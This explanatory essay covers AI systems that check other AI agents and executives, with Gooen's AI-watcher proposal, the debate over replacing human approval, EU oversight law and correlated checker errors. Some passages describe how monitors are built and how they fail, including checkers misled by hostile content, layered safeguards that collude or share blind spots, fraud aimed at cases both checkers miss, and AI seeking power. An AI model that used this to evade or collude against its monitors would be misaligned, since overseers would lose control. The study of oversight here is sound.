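# AI in the loop: using AI systems to supervise other AI systems and executives in organisations

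## What it means to put an AI in the loop

AI in the loop is an arrangement in which an AI system reviews decisions that people or other AI systems make, and can flag, delay or block them. The name comes from human in the loop, an older term for arrangements in which a person does the reviewing. Both kinds of review have become urgent because organisations now hand work to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out a task over many steps and act through other software. An agent can search files, write to a customer, change a record or move money.

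Suppose an online shop uses such an agent to answer customers. A customer writes that a laptop arrived broken, and the agent looks up the order and is about to refund £1,900. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists large refunds, order cancellations and payments among the high-risk actions that should go to a person until confidence in the agent grows. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records a request for approval instead of issuing the refund, saves the state of the run and waits. Once an answer comes, the run continues from the same point, with or without the refund. The answer may come from "a person or policy", so the pause doesn't determine who or what does the checking.

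A support manager could check a proposed refund by opening the order, looking at the customer's photographs, and approving or refusing it. A second AI system could also do this, given the customer's messages, the proposed refund and the shop's rules, and would probably answer in seconds. The shop could also use both, but the results would depend heavily on how it combined them. If the AI reviews every refund and passes only the doubtful ones to the manager, the manager never sees a bad refund that the AI approves. If every large refund needs approval from both, either checker can stop a bad one, but the shop pays for the manager's time on each refund, and either checker could wrongly refuse an honest customer.

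Few shops would closely supervise an AI's decisions about a £12 phone case. *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves the agent without limits. OpenAI's guide to building agents suggests rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating then triggers an automatic check or a handover to a person.

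### Two senses of the phrase

The loop is a circuit of information. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes how, in automated systems generally, sensors record the environment, an algorithm turns the recordings into a result, and the result becomes a command that changes the environment. With the refund agent, the customer sends a message, the agent makes a decision, money moves, and the customer writes again.

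Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use "AI in the loop" only for systems in which a person decides and the AI assists. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes, and the AI suggests that she reconsider. She may reply that the pain is acute and has to come down, or she may learn of a condition the patient never mentioned and change the prescription. She could still treat patients without the AI, whereas a video recommender that learns from users' corrections could not work without its AI. Accuracy is therefore a fairly informative measure of the recommender, but the physician's AI should be judged by its effect on her patients. *KnowledgeShovel* (2022), which describes a tool for extracting scientific data from documents, used the phrase in the same way, and *Human-AI Collaboration via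 Conditional Delegation* (2022) gives the related labels "machine-in-the-loop" and "algorithm-in-the-loop" for AI that recommends while a person makes the final decision.

The debate about governing AI in organisations is mostly about AI that oversees rather than helps. Such an AI checks decisions on the organisation's behalf, and its objections have consequences whether or not the decision-maker welcomes them. The difference between helping and overseeing can be small. The steroid warning is already a check of sorts, but the software is the physician's tool while she may dismiss the warning. If the hospital holds the prescription until a pharmacist has looked at the warning, the same software with the same output becomes a form of oversight.

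"Human in the loop" also has conflicting meanings. Natarajan and colleagues use it for systems in which the AI is in control and people supply corrections. In *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary of that country's guidance, it means nearly the opposite: the person keeps full control and the AI may offer suggestions. In most governance uses, a human in the loop must approve a system's decision, or can stop it, before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the system goes ahead by default, and steps in when something looks wrong. A human over the loop supervises less closely and adjusts the system's settings, a role that the PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, clarified in its 2020 edition of the framework.

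One product can mix these roles. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent in Google's browser tries to get the user's permission before it completes a purchase, which puts the user in the loop. The agent also logs each step as it works, and the user can pause or stop the task at any time, which puts the user on the loop.

### What a checker supervises, when, and with what power

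*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when the risk calls for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also includes the ability to intervene in its definition, and warns that adding a person does not ensure better outcomes. Both papers are about human overseers, but their definitions apply fairly easily to an AI checker.

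The refund agent is easy to supervise because the checker gives one verdict on one action. A process is harder to supervise because it can go wrong without any single decision looking wrong. If the shop's system refuses customers from one postcode far more often than others, the pattern appears only across weeks of decisions. Gaube and colleagues call work at this level systemic oversight, and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. An executive, such as the director who sets the refund policy, may also tell staff to approve a friend's claims. A checker would have to look for that in messages, approvals and accounts, and report to somebody the director does not control, such as the board.

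Timing changes what a check can achieve. The EU supervisor distinguishes oversight before a system goes into use, in real time, and in later audits. It treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential because an operator can still step in before harm occurs. A real-time check can make the agent wait for the result, or it can run alongside the agent and interrupt it if the check fails. OpenAI's software for building agents runs checks alongside by default. This saves time and does little harm when the agent is drafting an email, but if the agent is issuing a refund, the money may be gone before the check fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates recommendation, decision and execution, and a check can sit between any two of these. An audit comes after all three and can't recover a loss by itself, but it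 can examine the whole pattern of actions and lead to a better rule.

Some checkers can only advise the decision-maker, who may ignore them, or flag problems to someone else. In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Ozzie Gooen proposes AI oversight of whole organisations and suggests starting around this level, with heavily restricted systems that monitor communications and flag possible misconduct but hold no executive powers. Other checkers can delay an action until someone responds, or veto it. Parker describes a veto in Chrome's agent, where a second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed step and rejects those that do not serve the user's stated goal. The agent then has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

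### How to measure a checker

Suppose an AI checker reviews 100 refunds that the shop's agent proposed, and a careful audit later finds that 10 of them were wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Refund was wrong | Refund was acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flagged it | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Checker let it pass | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of real errors that the checker flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable decisions that the checker wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, 8 of 17, or about 47%. Engineers often call the catch rate recall, the miss rate the false-negative rate, and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate.

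Accuracy alone would mislead the shop, because this checker judges 89 out of 100 refunds correctly, while a checker that never flagged anything would judge 90 correctly.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the catch rate stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, but only one refund in 100 is wrong. Among 10,000 refunds, 100 are then errors. The checker flags 80 of them, along with 990 good refunds, so precision drops to about 7%. The manager now sees about twelve false alarms for every real error, and may well stop checking the flagged refunds carefully. A stricter setting would catch more of the errors, but it would usually raise more false alarms too.

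A second checker's usefulness to the shop depends largely on whether it catches the two bad refunds that got through. That depends on error correlation, the degree to which two checkers go wrong on the same cases. When both accept something false, which is called false agreement, neither flags it.

### How a language model becomes a checker

The checker is often a language model from the same family as the agent, given a narrower task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for a coding agent whose users would otherwise approve its actions one by one. The checker sees the user's messages and the commands the agent is about to run. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make the wrong decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile text. Its fixed instructions are to judge a command by what it would do,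 however harmless its wording, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Customers can add rules about what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The checker first gives only a yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the command, it reviews the command again, this time with written reasoning. When a command is blocked, the agent receives the reason. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the matter goes to the user.

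For the refund, the equivalent would be the customer's messages, the amount and the destination account, with an instruction to block any payment that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a new account. The model's answer is only text, so ordinary software has to enforce it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the checking model fills in a yes-or-no field and a line of reasoning, and the program stops the run if the field is yes. Somebody also has to decide what happens when no answer arrives. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises against going ahead with the action in that case.

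A checker can make worse decisions if it sees too much or too little. When Anthropic's engineers included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the checker did worse on their test set of actions that overstepped the user's wishes. When they showed it only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Chrome's critic sees only a description of the proposed action, not the unfiltered web content behind it. This makes a checker harder to mislead, but with so little information the refund checker could not tell whether the laptop was broken.

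Such checks are already in ordinary use. Anthropic made the automated check the default for new coding sessions on several paid plans from August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in an October update it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Three positions

Gooen wants to add AI to human oversight while keeping the human overseers. His "AI watchers" would eventually monitor AI agents and staff as well as leaders, and sensitive actions would need authorisation from both a human and an AI.

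Emre Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), he argues that AI systems should check individual decisions because no person can keep up with them. He would have people write the rules, set the thresholds and routes for escalation, and take responsibility for the outcome.

Others hold that a particular person must keep the power to overrule the system. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) takes this view and points to laws and proposals that require it. Singapore's guidance for AI agents is similar. Under it, organisations should define significant checkpoints at which a human has to approve, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance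 Framework For Agentic AI* dates the guidance to January 2026 and describes it as voluntary.

Much of the disagreement depends on factual questions. Gooen expects people and AI systems to fail in different ways, so that few problems get past both, and this can be measured. Kazim's division of labour needs AI checkers that catch enough errors, with few enough false alarms, when no person approves each verdict. Anyone who insists on a human approver has to consider automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and therefore what a person adds once an AI has checked. It is also unclear how well AI agents manage other AI agents, and whether an AI can oversee executives who may have bought it and can switch it off.

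## The case for adding AI to human oversight

Ozzie Gooen, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, makes this case in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay he published on the Effective Altruism Forum in the first half of 2024. The essay mentions the November 2023 crisis on OpenAI's board, and *LLM-Secured Systems* (Gooen, 2024), a companion piece of 18 June, refers to the essay as an earlier post.

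"Superhuman" here describes reliability rather than intelligence. Gooen thinks that an organisation with the right AI systems could become far less likely to lie or take bribes than groups of people are today. Besides checking leaders, he would have AI advise them, help organisations negotiate, and write secure software for managerial decisions. He says the essay came from rough brainstorming, and it offers arguments and analogies but no experiments.

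### From powerful leaders to AI monitors

Gooen starts with leaders because a small number of people in governments and companies make decisions that affect everyone else. Making them somewhat more honest or better informed could therefore do more good than a programme aimed at the whole population. He doubts that boards can oversee leaders well enough, citing OpenAI and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. He also sees few alternatives to AI. He knows of no nonprofit devoted to improving boards, expects little from better voting systems, and considers current forecasting tools far from useful to executives. These arguments support trying AI but don't provide evidence that it would work.

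Few leaders would agree to be watched around the clock, but developers can build an AI system so that others can inspect everything it does. Gooen thinks that weak AI systems especially could be easier to oversee than people and better at overseeing. A company could begin by requiring teams to use a designated AI system for decisions where deception is most likely, such as choosing a supplier. In the companion piece, Gooen compares such a system with a human lawyer who guards a client's secrets. Nobody can monitor the lawyer day and night for leaks, but the client can log everything an AI system does, choose a version that others have already tested, and erase its memory after the job.

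This advantage applies only to the AI monitor. Even if it is completely open to inspection, it may have to read the director's email, so the director still has to accept some surveillance.

Human oversight also has no good answer to who oversees the overseers. A manager answers to an executive, the executive to a board, and the board to shareholders or regulators who rarely see what happens inside the company. Anyone added above them would need oversight too. Gooen would put AI systems at the highest level and test them thoroughly. Human evaluators would then oversee those systems without seeing critical private information, and the organisation would discuss with outside parties whether the evaluators were doing their job well.

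People still check the AI, and somebody still has to check those people, so adding AI does not end the chain of oversight. But an AI overseer may be easier to inspect than a human one. Evaluators could run the same AI on thousands of invented fraud cases with known answers, which they could hardly do with the chair of a board.

### Reporting misconduct without exposing everything else

Gooen addresses the privacy problem mainly in the companion piece, which describes how the reporting would work. The organisation puts its confidential records in a store that only the AI can read. An outsider, such as an auditor, sends a question. The AI searches the records, uses preset instructions to decide how much it may reveal, and replies with only what the outsider needs. It logs every question and answer, and refers uncertain cases to a person. If a third party set the system up to monitor someone,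 its instructions would balance that person's privacy against the need to reveal important facts.

In one of his examples, the system could confirm that a suspect was not at the scene of a crime without disclosing where the suspect was. A board could similarly ask whether any director had approved a payment to a relative, and receive the details of that payment without the rest of the director's correspondence.

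Ordinary software can limit the damage if the AI makes a mistake. Gooen suggests capping its output at, for example, 20 lines per person per day, or adding the AI to an existing permissions system where it can only restrict access further. But he considered the models of mid-2024 too unreliable and opaque for confidential data in most applications.

Even a better model could report only on the records it holds. Gooen acknowledges that proving those records complete might mean monitoring everything a person does. That would bring back the surveillance the scheme was meant to avoid. He expects such thorough monitoring to come later and only in exceptional circumstances.

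### Why two imperfect checkers might be enough

The main argument for adding AI to human oversight is that people and AI fail in different ways. Gooen says that each has predictable weaknesses, but that few strategies seem able to defeat both together. For example, a threat that frightens a manager may have no effect on software, and the software may accept a document that the manager would find absurd.

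The arithmetic is simple. The share of errors that get past both checkers is

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(AI misses, given that the person missed).

Suppose a manager and an AI checker each miss 20% of bad payments. If their misses are unrelated, 20% of 20%, or 4%, of bad payments get through both checks. If they miss exactly the same payments, 20% still get through and the AI has added nothing. If the AI catches everything the manager misses, none get through. Nobody can therefore tell from the two separate miss rates how much the AI would help.

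The argument works only if the errors differ. Gooen later illustrated the danger with hypothetical figures in *Design Patterns*, part of a framework for delegating work safely to AI. He wrote the framework with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude, according to *About This Site*. Three layers that each stop 90% of failures should together stop 99.9%. But if the layers share blind spots, influence one another or collude, they might stop only 95%, letting through one failure in 20 instead of one in 1,000. His warning signs include several checks that use models from the same provider, a single team that designed all the safeguards, and checkers that get their context from the system they are checking.

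A person and an AI probably share fewer errors than two models from one provider do. But a manager who reads the AI's verdict on a payment before examining the payment may adopt the AI's mistake instead of catching it.

An extra check can add little to existing ones. Anthropic ran an additional review of a sample of its training data and rewards, looking for conflicts with its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the review found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and the company stopped running it routinely. The checks may have overlapped almost completely, or there may have been little left to find.

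Each checker also has to catch enough bad payments to be useful. An AI that catches only 5% of the bad payments the manager misses lowers the share getting through from 20% to 19%. The AI may also block acceptable payments. If the manager and the AI each wrongly block 10% of acceptable payments, independently of each other, a rule that lets either of them block a payment will block 19% of acceptable payments.

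A flag is useful only if someone acts on it. If the AI flags 80% of bad payments but staff follow up only one flag in four, the organisation stops only about 20% of those payments. Following up matters most when the flag concerns an executive, because the employee who receives it may depend on that executive for their job.

These calculations also assume that errors are accidental, but someone who intends to deceive will look for cases that both checkers miss. A company could find little overlap in honest mistakes and still be exposed to deliberate fraud. Gooen's claim is about strategies, so it holds only if the shared weaknesses are both few and hard to find. He offers it as an impression, without data.

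### Monitors, double approval and rising standards

Gooen would start with monitors that can only flag possible misconduct. A faulty monitor could flag an innocent person or miss a guilty one, but it couldn't dismiss anyone or move money. It would still have some influence over a board that relied on it to detect misconduct, because the board would learn mostly about the cases it flagged. Gooen would give such systems more responsibilities only as people gained confidence in them.

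Suppose a company requires both a human and an AI to approve sensitive actions, and its finance director wants to send £5 million to a new supplier. Neither the director nor the AI can make the payment alone. A corrupt director would have to deceive the AI as well, and a malfunctioning AI could send the money only if the director carelessly approved it. Companies already require two signatures on large payments, but the second signatory may be a friend or subordinate of the first.

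However, double approval covers only actions that software can hold back. It doesn't prevent omissions, because a director can ignore a safety report without anyone's approval. Gooen also doesn't say who settles a disagreement between the director and the AI. If the director can overrule the AI, double approval only delays the payment and leaves a record.

His most ambitious mechanism is a set of government standards that tighten step by step. He would apply it first to AI companies, which have the technical skill and, given what they are building, a great need for oversight. If they say they are developing safe AI for the public good, he thinks it reasonable to ask them to accept AI-assisted oversight of their own activities. Governments would begin with demanding rules and narrow permissions. The companies would develop AI up to the permitted limit and use it to build better governance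 tools to meet the rules. Regulators, evaluators and auditors would adopt some of those tools. Regulators would then review the results, update the standards, perhaps relax some measures if this looked very safe, and repeat the cycle.

Some standards might be impossible to meet at first, which Gooen accepts as long as future AI offers a way to meet them eventually. Regulators who demand a given level of honesty also need a way to measure it, which is a harder problem, and he concedes that setting such benchmarks is not straightforward. The companies would also be supplying tools that regulators use to check them, so he wants independent auditors with technical expertise and an adversarial mandate to ensure that companies can't deceive the regulators or themselves.

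Anthropic backed a related idea in the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap, a "regulatory ladder" in which requirements rise with risk. Transparency and basic oversight would suffice for today's most advanced models. More capable ones would need rigorous external testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight, and the most capable might need regulation closer to that of nuclear energy or finance. Unlike the ladder, Gooen's plan would also require companies to earn permission to go further by showing how well they govern themselves.

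### The objections Gooen answers

Gooen argues that safer AI could help to oversee more advanced AI, much as people already use technology against the misuse of technology and politicians to oversee other politicians. People who fear that advanced AI could seize control may object to giving AI a role at the top of organisations. Gooen agrees that replacing leaders with an untested system would be reckless, but he says many kinds of AI could help with governance without being able to improve themselves dangerously or seek power.

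This is a good answer for a monitor that can only raise flags, but it weakens as monitors gain functions, which his plan allows. He adds that truly dangerous AI might gain power wherever people first deployed it, and that he suspects the protection outweighs the risk. He gives no evidence for either point.

The second objection in the essay is that several capable AI systems responding to one another could make an organisation too complex for people to follow. Gooen calls this a serious challenge and would invest heavily in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Still, he expects careful use of AI to make organisations more predictable overall, because individual leaders with unchecked biases already make many important decisions. He compares the likely gains to those from standard units of measurement and building codes.

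I̶n̶

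## Should AI checks replace human approval?

Gooen proposes having an AI approve sensitive actions alongside a person. Emre Kazim, whose company sells software for governing AI, wants to remove the person from most individual decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want people to keep overseeing agents, but with far better support. Both sides think the common arrangement, in which a person clicks "approve" each time an agent asks, works badly. They disagree about whether software should take over approval or organisations should make it a job people can do well.

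### Let AI check decisions while people set the rules

Kazim begins his argument in SiliconANGLE by noting that a single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour. Even at ten seconds each, checking one million transactions an hour would require nearly 2,800 reviewers working at the same time.

Speed makes this worse, because when trading software sets off a market crash or advertising software overspends, the damage spreads before anyone notices, and a person who reviews it later can only explain what happened. Agents are also hard to follow, because one task may run through hundreds of steps and leave a log too dense for anyone to interpret. Kazim doesn't think weekly reviews or sampled audits amount to real oversight of such systems.

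He would have one AI system watch another continuously and alert people to serious risks. People would write the rules for when an AI may act alone, when it must escalate a case and when it must stop. In the online shop, managers might let the AI checker settle any refund under £500 if the customer has sent photographs of the damage, and have it send all other refunds to a person. Nobody would individually review the refunds that the checker settled.

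Critics compare using AI to supervise AI to letting the police govern themselves. Kazim replies that the comparison holds only if the oversight is opaque and the system checks itself, and he sets three conditions to prevent that. The checker must be separate from the system it checks, people must define its rules and thresholds, and the organisation must log every action and be able to inspect and reverse it. He says internal audit, the department that checks a company's own operations, already works this way.

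The comparison with internal audit is only partly convincing. Boards rely on auditors to go through records that no director has time to read. But internal auditors have traditionally worked from samples and after the event, the kind of review Kazim rejects for AI. They are also people, whom a board can question about a judgement and replace if the answer is poor.

The condition about reversing actions narrows the proposal considerably. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists emails to outsiders, financial transactions, changes to live databases and the release of new code as irreversible, and companies want agents to do all of these. Kazim's thresholds would presumably send the riskier ones to a person, but the number of approvals would then grow again. If the AI escalated 1% of a million transactions an hour, and each review took five minutes, the company would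 still need more than 800 reviewers at any one time.

Kazim gives no figures on how many errors AI checkers catch, and his company would benefit if readers agreed with him. But other work supports his claim about human limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than their overseers can scrutinise, and warns that an organisation can pass it long before any failure gets through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one carefully, while a reviewer who has already approved 300 harmless actions approves a malicious one out of habit. This paper's results come from modelling, not from a study of people.

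Several companies that sell agents described the same problem to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without scrutiny after seeing many of them, as a core vulnerability. All three companies would also gain commercially from agents that ask for approval less often.

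### Keep people in charge and give them better support

Mitchell and colleagues agree that people are failing as overseers, but they blame the way developers and employers have designed the work. Their position paper draws on decades of research into automation and reports no new experiment.

One argument for AI checks is that an agent's user has too much to do at once. She wants her own task finished, but she must also judge whether each step is safe, keep track of the plan, and read reasoning and results that arrive faster than she can review them. As requests for approval pile up, she stops reading them closely. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness and deadlines rather than trust, and a tool that used it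 to decide what to permit in future could allow actions the user doesn't trust the agent to take.

Overseers' skill also declines, though more slowly than their attention. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" when they apply this argument to AI agents.

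Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the AI could get worse too, through what they call a potential feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate many models partly on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues don't show this happening in any deployed agent.

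The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that professionals may lose skills if they review AI's work instead of doing their own. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, for example, may no longer sense when the other side has left something out on purpose. Better AI would speed up the loss because people would do less of the work themselves. To show how fast AI is improving, the article cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The best model scored 39% in late 2023 and roughly 94% in 2026.

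Those scores show how fast AI has improved, but not that anyone's skill has declined. They may even support Kazim's position, since a system that outperforms experts at a task could also be better at checking that task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on declining skill and vigilance among people who use AI for long periods. Some of it is only loosely related to an overseer's job, such as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The World Economic Forum article acknowledges that Anthropic, whose data on AI use it cites, declined to predict widespread loss of skill.

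Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Applied to the manager who approves refunds, they might look like this:

| Group | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have the manager record her own decision before she sees the agent's |
| Decision design | Let software check the sums, and show her related refunds together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors among the refunds and see whether she catches them |
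| Training and exercises | Have her handle some claims without any AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks and rotate staff between tasks |
| Role design | Drop any target for the number of refunds she approves |

Planted errors look especially useful because they test a reviewer's attention directly, regardless of how alert she thinks she is. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes the same method in X-ray screening. Software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them.

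Other improvements would make human approval less disruptive. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on a disputed action, so that the agent can continue with everything else. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can already hand an action back to a person, who can change its details or add context before it runs, instead of only approving or rejecting it.

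The remedies have drawbacks, several of which Mitchell and colleagues admit. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Users may also dislike systems that discourage them from relying on AI. More seriously, breaks, rotation and unaided practice improve the quality of reviewers' attention but worsen the shortage of it, because each person can review fewer cases.

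Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while a plan is already running. They also reject the claim that better-trained models will soon make oversight unnecessary, because that would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and training on the approvals of inattentive users could push models in the wrong direction.

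Mitchell and colleagues would still use AI in oversight. Software could verify anything that needs no judgement, and what they call "guardian agents" could alert a reviewer whose attention seems to be slipping. Kazim would keep people for escalated cases. The two proposals differ on routine decisions that need judgement, such as whether a photograph really shows a broken laptop. Kazim would leave these to the AI checker, while Mitchell and colleagues would reserve a person's attention for them.

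### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This would include an agent that screens job applicants. On Nannini and colleagues' reading, it would not normally include the refund agent, unless that agent fed into credit or insurance decisions.

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. For AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

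The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that they must also have the technical knowledge, training and authority to act when necessary.

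This does not mean that a recruiter must approve every rejection. Nannini and colleagues interpret the article to mean that the form of oversight depends on the risk assessment. Reviewing actions afterwards may be enough for some systems, but not where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

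Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, go further and argue that approving every case isn't oversight. They compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch, and think only the human on the loop can be an overseer. One person may hold both roles, but a recruiter who approves everything unread is only a gate. The European Commission seems to take a similar view of token reviewers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system still counts as high-risk when its human reviewer has no real power to reverse its decisions.

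This supports Kazim's position more than that of employers who treat a click as oversight. Baum and Laux recognise a form of control similar to his, in which people set limits before a system runs, watch how it behaves and then revise the limits. They think this may remain workable when agents act too fast for anyone to follow. But their definition of a human overseer also requires someone who is prepared to monitor the system and intervene, so a committee that set the limits and never looked at the results would not qualify.

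In September 2025, the EDPS published a paper on the practical side of human oversight, which expressly offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves decisions and isn't merely a formality. Following work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets four conditions: the overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role.

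Its cases show how an organisation can fail to meet these conditions even with a person in the loop. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but they had too much work and too little training to do so properly, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but management judged them by how many they issued.

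An AI checker can support these duties but can't satisfy them alone, because the law assigns oversight to natural persons. The same seems true of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. If one AI system rejects a job applicant and a second confirms the rejection, the decision is still solely automated. The AI Act's duties have not taken effect yet, so no court has tested how much of the oversight work a person may leave to software.

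AI checks could still give human reviewers substantial support. The EDPS notes that people who review only a sample of decisions often find harm too late and may never find errors outside the sample. An AI checker could look at every application and send the doubtful ones to a recruiter before the rejection goes out. It could also record what it flagged and how the recruiter responded. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) concludes that such a record may serve as evidence of oversight but does not by itself fulfil the duty. A checker also could not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

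### Who answers for a wrong decision

Many people want a human approver because somebody has to answer for mistakes. Kazim replies that accountability "moves up the stack", from those who review outputs to those who design the system and set its limits.

There is a good argument for this. The EDPS warns organisations against blaming the person at the controls for failures that began with poor design, training or procedures. It cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Nannini and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sponge", from Fink's legal analysis of Article 14. A support clerk who approves her three-hundredth refund of the day fits both descriptions. The director who set her workload had far more influence over the outcome and would answer for it under Kazim's scheme.

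AI checks can also leave nobody higher up taking responsibility. Suppose an AI checker approves the wrongful rejection of a job applicant. The vendor may say that the employer chose the thresholds, the employer may say that it relied on the vendor's product, and nobody at either company has read the application. The tamper-proof logs that Kazim recommends would show what happened, but they help only if someone has the duty to read them and the power to change the rule. The applicant also needs a person who can reconsider her case, but Kazim doesn't discuss appeals.

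Keeping a human approver doesn't guarantee accountability either. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, notes that human oversight policies often fail to stabilise accountability in the ways regulators expect. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says which person in a company the required human is. An employer could address this before the system goes live by naming one person responsible for each rule and another to hear appeals.

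### What each side would have to concede

Suppose Kazim is right that people cannot keep up, and that AI checkers catch enough errors to be trusted with routine decisions. Mitchell and colleagues would have to accept that rest, training and good design cannot make individual human review possible in work such as card fraud detection. They could reply that organisations partly choose the volume of decisions they handle. A shop can make customers wait a day for a refund while a manager looks at the claim, but a bank can't hold every card payment that long. For card payments, Mitchell and colleagues would have to accept letting AI decide, with people setting limits, studying the pattern of errors and hearing appeals.

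If Mitchell and colleagues are right about attention and skill, moving people up, as Kazim proposes, would not protect either. The managers who set thresholds would see even fewer ordinary cases than today's approvers do, while the staff who handle escalations would see only difficult cases and have little routine practice. Kazim recommends training executives in the aims of AI governance, but that wouldn't maintain anyone's skill at judging refunds or job applications. To maintain it, an organisation would have to pay people to do some of the work unaided and recheck some of the cases the AI had passed, which would use up part of the saving that made AI checks attractive. Otherwise, nobody might notice a badly chosen threshold, and executives would be accountable for a system they could no longer judge.

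Both factual claims could be true, and AI checkers could also miss too much. An organisation in that position couldn't rely on human or AI checkers for fast, irreversible decisions. It would have to slow its agents down or give them fewer such decisions.

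## Do different checkers make different mistakes?

Gooen's double approval and Kazim's AI checkers both depend on the second check catching errors that the first missed. That is doubtful when the checker and the agent are closely related models. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an experiment with an AI-run shop, the AI manager and its subordinate ran on the same model. Most research on shared errors compares AI models with one another, so it doesn't show how much an AI's errors overlap with a person's.

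### How often two checkers accept the same error

Suppose 10,000 customers ask the online shop for refunds they aren't owed. The agent would wrongly accept 10% of these claims and the AI checker 5%. The shop loses money only when both accept the same bad claim, which is false agreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens:

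FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

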